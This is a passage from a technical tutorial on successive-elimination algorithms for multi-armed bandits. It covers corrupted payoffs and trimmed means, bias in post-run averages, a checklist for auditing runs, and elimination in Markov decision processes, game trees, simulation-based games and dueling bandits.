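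The frequently chosen layers are fast but fragile, so when a slower layer drops an arm, all the layers faster than it drop that arm too. If a fast layer has no arms left, the algorithm samples from the fastest layer that still has one. A poor arm may stay in play until a slow enough layer has collected the usual number of samples, so the regret can grow in proportion to C. The protection also requires the attacker to alter the payoff without knowing which layer the algorithm will choose.

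Corruption may instead affect a steady share of the samples, as when a laboratory misreports some of its tests. Beyond a certain point, more data then don't help. Suppose 10 per cent of payoffs are false, always 0 for arm 1 and always 1 for arm 2. The observed means settle at 0.81 and 0.82 instead of the true 0.9 and 0.8, so a procedure that ignores the corruption will eventually choose arm 2 with high confidence. This kind of corruption reverses the order of these two arms when the false share exceeds about 9.1 per cent.

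Mukherjee, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Mean-based Best Arm Identification in Stochastic Bandits under Reward Contamination*, adapt successive elimination to this kind of corruption. Let q be an upper limit on the share of false payoffs. For each arm, the algorithm discards a fraction q/2 of the payoffs at each end of the range and averages the rest. It drops an arm when this trimmed mean is more than 2γ_t below the highest one, where

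γ_t = (σ/(1−q))·√( (2/t)·ln(π²Kt²/(12δ)) ).

For q = 0.1, the factor 1/(1−q) makes the margin 11 per cent wider. This widening doesn't remove the lasting uncertainty in each mean, which is of order σq·√(ln(1/q)). The data can't identify the best arm unless its mean exceeds every other arm's by more than twice this uncertainty.

The algorithm also takes at least (8/q²)·ln(1/δ) samples of each arm before dropping any arm, so that it can separate true payoffs from outliers. With q = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, that is about 2,400 samples per arm, or 12,000 for five arms, whereas an entire run without corruption would typically take 9,737 samples. This minimum grows as q shrinks, so assuming a very low rate of corruption can make the run longer.

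Trimming suits some payoffs better than others. If a headline has a click rate of 0.02, discarding 5 per cent of the payoffs at each end removes every click. In a simulation with normal payoffs, an earlier method based on medians needed slightly fewer samples than elimination with trimmed means. But the median can be misleading for skewed payoffs, and for 0/1 payoffs it is usually 0 or 1.

A large difference between an arm's ordinary and trimmed means suggests that outliers are affecting the result. With 0/1 payoffs, no single value looks suspicious, so the experimenter has to check the source of the data. Auditing a random sample of payoffs can put an upper bound on the fraction that are false.

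### Averages that mislead after the run

Even with uncorrupted payoffs and fixed means, the averages at the end of a run are biased. Suppose an arm has 0/1 payoffs and a mean of 0.5, and we sample it once, stop if the payoff is 0, and otherwise sample it once more. The average is 0 half the time, 0.5 a quarter of the time and 1 a quarter of the time, so its expected value is 0.375. It falls below the true mean because a first payoff of 0 ends the sampling, so no later payoff can offset it.

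Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2019), in *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?*, distinguish three sources of bias in an arm's average payoff. Sampling an arm more often when its payoffs have been high biases its average downwards. Stopping the experiment when an arm looks good, or choosing to report the arm that looks best, biases the average upwards. These results hold whether the aim is to earn payoffs or to find the best arm.

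In successive elimination, the averages of dropped arms are usually too low. Some effects raise the winner's average and others lower it, but it is often too high because the run ends when the winner's lead happens to be large. The difference between the winner's average and a dropped arm's average is therefore likely to be larger than the true gap.

Wide margins keep this bias small. For arm 5 in the example, it is on the order of 0.01, compared with a standard error of 0.05 after 82 samples. The bias can be much larger when a procedure drops arms after a few samples or picks the best of many similar arms.

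The always-valid intervals already allow for all three sources of bias. For an unbiased estimate, the experimenter should fix a number of new samples in advance and average only those, because including the old samples would bring back the bias. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 740 new samples of the winner give a 95 per cent interval of ±0.05.

### Checking a finished run

Someone judging a finished run needs the log of eliminations as well as the final result. The following checks go from the calculations to the data and then to the claim:

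1. **Recompute each elimination.** Use the radius fixed before sampling, confirm that it covers every look, and check that the required lead was two radii or came from a valid test of the difference.
2. **Compare the noise with the assumption.** If an arm's payoffs vary more than the assumed scale allows, recompute the intervals with a safe scale and restore any arm that is no longer separated.
3. **Compare the run's length with a forecast.** Using the observed gaps, work out when each arm should have left. Very early exits suggest narrow intervals, while a long stalemate suggests a tie or a lost best arm.
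4. **Look for changes over time.** Check whether any arm's successive intervals fail to overlap, and find out what may have changed since the algorithm last sampled each dropped arm. If there is doubt, sample all the arms again.
5. **Count the false payoffs that would matter.** With 0/1 payoffs and equal sample counts, multiply an arm's deficit by its number of samples. Arm 5's deficit of 0.6 after 82 samples means that changing 49 payoffs would erase it.
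6. **Match the claim to the reason for stopping.** If more than one arm was left, the report shouldn't name the leader as the best.
7. **Check how the report estimates the payoffs.** Averages from the run need their always-valid intervals, and a headline figure for the winner should come from new samples.

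## Sequential decisions and games

So far, an arm's value has been the average payoff from sampling it directly. In a sequential problem, an action's value also depends on the choices that follow it, and in a game it depends on what the other players do. The procedure must then build the action's confidence interval from the intervals for those other choices. If those intervals are wide, the learner may be unable to decide whether to eliminate the action, however often it samples it.

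### Actions with later consequences

In a Markov decision process, the learner is in one of several states. Each action brings a payoff and moves the learner to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action. A car owner, for example, decides at regular intervals whether to keep the car or trade it in, and the state is the car's age. A payoff that arrives k steps from now is multiplied by γ^k, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1, so later payoffs count for less. The long-run value of action a in state s, written Q*(s, a), is the expected total of discounted payoffs from taking a now and choosing as well as possible afterwards.

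Suppose the discount factor γ is 0.9, and an action always gives a reward of 1 and leads to a state whose value is known only to lie between 4 and 6. The action's long-run value is then between 1 + 0.9 × 4 = 4.6 and 1 + 0.9 × 6 = 6.4. Repeating the action can't narrow this range unless the learner also finds out more about the next state's value.

Even-Dar and colleagues define an upper estimate for each action that allows for both kinds of uncertainty:

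Q_up(s, a) = R̂(s, a) + γ·Σ P̂(s′)·V_up(s′) + V_max·√( ln(ct²SA/δ) / n ).

Here R̂ is the average payoff observed for the action, P̂(s′) is the share of its n uses that led to state s′, and V_up(s′) is the highest upper estimate of any action in s′. S and A are the numbers of states and actions, t is the number of steps so far, c is a constant, and V_max is the largest possible long-run value. The lower estimate, Q_low, uses the lower values of the next states and subtracts the last term. Because the estimates depend on one another, a computer solves for them all together.

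Hoeffding's inequality doesn't apply directly to this formula, because V_up comes from the same data as the averages. The proof first replaces V_up with the true values of the next states, which are fixed numbers, so the inequality applies. Putting the upper estimates back can then only raise the result. Therefore, with probability at least 1 − δ, every Q* lies between its two estimates at all times.

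The elimination rule compares an action with the state it belongs to. Let V_low(s) be the highest lower estimate of any action in state s. The learner drops action a in state s when

Q_up(s, a) < V_low(s).

An action eliminated in one state may remain active in others. Sampling stops when the upper and lower estimates of every remaining action differ by less than ε(1−γ)/2. The learner then chooses the action with the highest lower estimate in each state.

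To see why the result is ε-optimal, let w be the largest remaining difference between an action's upper and lower estimates. The best action in each state is still active, so its lower estimate is at most w below its true value. The chosen action's lower estimate is at least as high, so choosing it loses at most w. Over all steps, the loss is at most w(1 + γ + γ² + …) = w/(1−γ), which is below ε/2 under the stopping rule. Even-Dar and colleagues use a general theorem that allows errors in both directions and gives a bound of ε. Because the lower estimates err in only one direction, sampling could stop at twice the width and the result would still be ε-optimal.

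Uncertainty accumulates quickly in these estimates. Suppose payoffs lie between 0 and 1, γ = 0.9, the observed averages are exact and every action has the same sampling radius b. The upper and lower estimates then differ by 2b/(1−γ), or 20b. To drop an action whose long-run value is 1 below the best, the learner needs b below 0.05. It must therefore use each action about 40,000 times the logarithm in the formula. Stopping with ε = 1 requires b below 0.0025 and 400 times as many uses, so elimination can be useful long before the stopping condition is met.

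The theorem guarantees a good policy only if the procedure stops. A learner that rarely reaches some state may wait a very long time for its confidence intervals there to narrow. Even-Dar and colleagues offer an alternative for cases where a simulator can start from any state. It works in phases and holds next-state values fixed during each one. This turns every state into an ordinary bandit problem, so any procedure for finding an ε-optimal arm can choose the action.

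### The comparison with Q-learning

Even-Dar and colleagues tested a version based on Q-learning that doesn't estimate the transition probabilities. Q-learning updates a running estimate of an action's long-run value after each use. Their version keeps two running estimates, one with a bonus added at each update and one with the bonus subtracted.

Only one of their experiments compares elimination with ε-greedy Q-learning, which takes a random action with a small probability ε and otherwise takes the action that looks best. The problem was to accept or reject data packets worth 1, 20 or 150 when the queue holds at most five, with a discount factor of γ = 0.99. They tried values of ε from 0.05 to 0.2 and reported results for the best, 0.1. Over 15 runs of 400,000 steps, elimination chose near-optimal actions more often and obtained a higher value, with much less variation between runs.

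The tested version didn't have the proven guarantee. Its upper and lower estimates started close together instead of far apart, its bonus had different constants, and it eliminated options only after an initial period of exploration. The result supports elimination as a practical method but doesn't test the 1 − δ guarantee.

The other experiments compared Q-learning that chose at random among all actions with an elimination version that chose at random among those still active. On random problems with 20 states and 50 actions per state, elimination needed about half as many samples for the same precision when each action could lead to only three states, and about 40 per cent fewer when it could lead to any state. Elimination also did clearly better on a car-replacement problem with 40 states and 41 actions. These gains show the value of not sampling poor actions, but an ε-greedy learner also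 samples them less often, so elimination might have a smaller advantage over it.

### Intervals in a game tree

When two players take turns, the value of a move depends on the opponent's best reply. *Monte-Carlo Tree Search by Best Arm Identification* (Kaufmann and Koolen, 2017) studies a tree of possible moves whose end points, or leaves, return random payoffs. In practice, a program often evaluates a position by finishing the game with random moves and recording a win or a loss. The model treats the average result as the position's true value, so a separation between two moves is only as meaningful as those evaluations.

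Intervals pass up the tree by two rules:

- Where the first player moves, the lower end is the highest lower end among the options, and the upper end is the highest upper end.
- Where the opponent moves, the lower end is the lowest lower end among the options, and the upper end is the lowest upper end.

If every leaf's interval contains its true mean, every interval higher up contains the true value of its position. The algorithm therefore only has to bound the probability that any leaf's interval misses its mean, however many levels the tree has.

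Suppose the first player has two moves, and the opponent has two replies to each. The payoffs are the first player's win rates.

| Position | Observed win rate | First interval | Later interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move 1, reply a | 0.60 | 0.48 to 0.72 | 0.52 to 0.68 |
| Move 1, reply b | 0.70 | 0.58 to 0.82 | 0.58 to 0.82 |
| Move 2, reply a | 0.95 | 0.83 to 1 | 0.83 to 1 |
| Move 2, reply b | 0.40 | 0.28 to 0.52 | 0.32 to 0.48 |
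| **Move 1** | | 0.48 to 0.72 | 0.52 to 0.68 |
| **Move 2** | | 0.28 to 0.52 | 0.32 to 0.48 |

A competent opponent would answer move 2 with reply b, which gives the first player 0.40, even though move 2 has the slightly higher average over the replies (0.675 compared with 0.65). The moves' confidence intervals overlap at first, but they separate after more samples of just two leaves.

Ruling out a move takes less evidence than confirming one. A single strong reply is enough to rule out move 2, whose upper end would be 0.48 even if the procedure had never sampled its reply a. To show that move 1 is worth at least 0.52, the procedure needs a lower end of at least 0.52 for both replies to that move.

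Kaufmann and Koolen's sampling rule picks a favourite move and a challenger, as LUCB does, and follows the one with the wider interval down the tree to a leaf, which it samples. At each of the first player's turns it takes the option whose interval has the highest upper end, and at each of the opponent's turns the one whose interval has the lowest lower end. In the example, it would concentrate on reply a to move 1 and reply b to move 2. The stopping rule is the same as LUCB's.

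The paper compares this rule with FindTopWinner, a 2014 elimination algorithm. FindTopWinner samples all remaining leaves equally, then removes any position whose estimated value clearly differs from that of the position above it. The table gives the average number of samples over 10,000 runs.

| Tree | Leaves | LUCB version | FindTopWinner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three options, two levels | 9 | 2,460 | 17,097 |
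| Three options, three levels | 27 | 1,551 | 20,730 |
| Ten options, three levels, random means | 1,000 | 141,811 | 2,254,560 |

The LUCB version chose wrongly in fewer than 1 per cent of runs on the first two trees and never on the third. FindTopWinner made no errors. Kaufmann and Koolen gave their own methods sharper intervals designed for 0/1 payoffs, so the difference may not be due entirely to the sampling rule.

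Their lower bound suggests that fewer samples could be enough. On the nine-leaf tree, it is about 457 samples at δ = 0.1, less than a fifth of what the new methods used. The ideal plan samples all three replies to the best move but only the strongest reply to each of the other moves, so it never samples the remaining four leaves. *ε-Good Action Identification in Fixed-Budget Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026) studies how to choose a good move with a fixed number of samples.

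### Games known only through a simulator

In many games the players choose at the same time, and the analyst can learn the payoffs of each combination of strategies, called a profile, only by running a simulator. The analyst usually wants to find the Nash equilibria, the profiles where no player can gain by switching strategy alone. In an ε-equilibrium, no player can gain more than ε by switching alone.

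If every estimated payoff is within r of its true value, every estimated gain from switching is within 2r of the true gain, because a gain is the difference between two payoffs. Every true equilibrium is therefore a 2r-equilibrium of the estimated game, and every 2r-equilibrium of the estimated game is a 4r-equilibrium of the true one. Areyan Viqueira, Cousins and Greenwald (2020), in *Improved Algorithms for Learning Equilibria in Simulation-Based Games*, use this fact in a procedure they call progressive sampling with pruning:

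1. Sample every active profile and compute a radius r that holds for all the payoffs together.
2. Stop if r has reached the target.
3. Otherwise, drop the payoffs that can't affect the equilibria, increase the sample size and repeat.

A game with two players and 30 strategies each has 900 profiles and 1,800 payoffs, which the union bound can easily cover. Areyan Viqueria, Cousins and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Equilibria of Simulation-Based Games*, also consider a method that bounds all the errors at once, but they calculate that at δ = 0.1 it could beat Hoeffding intervals with a union bound only in games with more than about 50 million payoffs.

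The kind of equilibrium determines what the procedure may drop. In a pure equilibrium, each player uses a single strategy. If one strategy trails another by more than 2r against a particular choice by the opponent, the trailing strategy and that choice can't form a pure equilibrium. In a mixed equilibrium, players may choose at random, so a comparison against one choice is not enough to rule out a strategy. The table shows one player's payoffs.

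| Strategy | Opponent plays left | Opponent plays right | Opponent tosses a fair coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| D | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Strategy C is never the best reply to a pure strategy, since A beats it against left and B beats it against right. But C is the best reply when the opponent plays left and right with equal probability, so it may belong to a mixed equilibrium. C beats D whatever the opponent does, including any random mixture, so D is dominated and the player would always gain by moving D's probability to C. The procedure can drop D once C's estimated payoff exceeds D's by more than 2r in both columns. One of the opponent's strategies may then become dominated if it was worth playing only against D.

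Areyan Viqueira and colleagues tested the stricter rule for mixed equilibria, with payoffs in a range of about 20 and a target radius of 0.125. In zero-sum games with 30 strategies per player, pruning with Hoeffding intervals cut the average number of samples from 28.4 million to 16.9 million. With only five strategies, it raised the number from 540,000 to 940,000, because few strategies dropped out and the schedule continued to larger sample sizes than equal sampling needed. The final radius was smaller in both cases, however. Pruning also failed in a game where two players decide when to grab a dollar, because many profiles in that game have the same payoffs and few strategies are therefore dominated.

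### When old estimates stay in the results

When an algorithm stops sampling a payoff early, an inaccurate estimate of it remains in the final game. *Regret Pruning for Learning Equilibria in Simulation-Based Games* (Mishra, Cousins and Greenwald, 2022) shows that this breaks part of the 2020 guarantee for pure equilibria, even when every confidence interval is valid throughout. In its counterexample, a player's two strategies have true payoffs of 2 and 1, the opponent has only one choice, and the target radius is 0.2. The algorithm correctly drops the second strategy early, when its estimate is 1.45. Further sampling brings the first strategy's estimate to 1.8. The final estimates differ by only 0.35, so the second strategy looks like a 0.4-equilibrium, although switching away from it would gain 1.

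The guarantee holds for exact pure equilibria of the estimated game, but the game may not have any. To cover approximate equilibria, Mishra and colleagues delay elimination until a payoff's estimate trails the leader's by more than both 2r and 3ε + r, where ε is the target radius. The leader's estimate can later fall by at most r + ε, so the dropped payoff still trails by more than 2ε at the end. An analyst could also keep a list of dropped profiles and exclude them from the final search.

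Mishra and colleagues also propose a faster rule for mixed equilibria. It keeps a strategy such as C in the game but stops sampling its payoff against left once the lower end of A's interval exceeds the upper end of C's by more than ε plus C's radius. They state that an exact mixed equilibrium of the estimated game is then a 2ε-equilibrium of the true game. The table above provides a counterexample. Suppose ε = 0.005, C's true payoffs are 0.48, its estimates are 0.6 and all the radii are 0.125 when the rule is applied. The rule stops sampling C in both columns. If the opponent is indifferent between left and right, the estimated game has an equilibrium in which C faces an opponent who plays left and right with equal probability. In the true game, switching from C to A gains 0.02, twice the stated limit, even though every interval contains its true payoff.

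In tests on random zero-sum games with 40 strategies per player, the repaired rule for pure equilibria used less than half the samples, at the smallest target radii, of a rule that dropped each payoff only when its own radius reached the target. The rule for mixed equilibria used over 40 per cent fewer samples. Someone who needs a guarantee for mixed equilibria can either drop only dominated strategies or estimate every payoff to the target radius.

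### When samples only say which arm won

Sometimes a sample is a comparison between arms. For example, a reader may be able to say which of two search results is more useful without being able to score either. Let P(i, j) be the probability that arm i beats arm j. *Best-of-Both-Worlds Multi-Dueling Bandits* (Akash, Gajane and Singh, 2026) considers two definitions of the best arm. Arm i is a Condorcet winner if P(i, j) is at least one half for every other arm j. A Borda winner is an arm with the highest Borda score, where arm i's score is the average of P(i, j) over all other arms j.

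The two can differ, as in this example with three arms:

| Arm | Against arm 1 | Against arm 2 | Against arm 3 | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| 2 | 0.45 | – | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.05 | – | 0.25 |

Arm 1 is the Condorcet winner because it narrowly beats both other arms, but arm 2 is the Borda winner because it beats arm 3 by a wide margin.

Under the Condorcet definition, an arm is eliminated as soon as the confidence interval for its probability of beating any one rival lies wholly below one half. If Hoeffding intervals are checked once and δ = 0.05 is shared among the three pairs, about 12 comparisons with arm 2 can eliminate arm 3, and about 960 with arm 1 can eliminate arm 2. These eliminations identify arm 1 as the Condorcet winner only if one exists, and verifying that takes another 960 comparisons, between arms 1 and 3.

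The Borda definition compares arms by their average results against all opponents. Comparing an arm with a random opponent gives a 0/1 payoff whose mean is the arm's Borda score, so the ordinary intervals and tests apply. At the same error level, arm 3 drops out after about 48 such comparisons, and arms 1 and 2 need about 426 each.

A dropped arm must remain available as an opponent. If an elimination procedure stopped using arm 3 after ruling it out, only the comparison between arms 1 and 2 would count, and arm 1 would win. The elimination procedure of Akash and colleagues therefore draws opponents from all the other arms, including dropped ones. After N comparisons, its confidence radius is √(20K·ln(2K²T/δ)/N), where T is the planned number of rounds. With three arms, this is about eleven times as wide as Hoeffding's radius with the same logarithm, so the procedure is much slower than the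 definition requires.

Preferences can also form a cycle, with arm 1 beating arm 2, arm 2 beating arm 3 and arm 3 beating arm 1. Then there is no Condorcet winner, and a procedure that drops every arm shown to lose to another will eventually drop them all. Akash and colleagues cite a large dataset of web search rankings that has no Condorcet winner. A Borda winner always exists, though several arms may tie. The two definitions agree when a Condorcet winner exists and preferences are strongly transitive, meaning that if i tends to beat j and j tends to beat k, then i beats k at least as often as i beats j and at least as often as j beats k. The example breaks this condition because arm 1 would have to beat arm 3 with probability at least 0.95.

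Some systems compare more than two arms at once and report only the winner. Akash and colleagues fill all the places in such a comparison with copies of two arms, so each result is still a win for one of the two. Contests between copies of the same arm pull the win rate towards one half. With four places, a true win rate of 0.55 becomes 0.533. The better arm still wins more often, but detecting the difference takes 2.25 times as many rounds.
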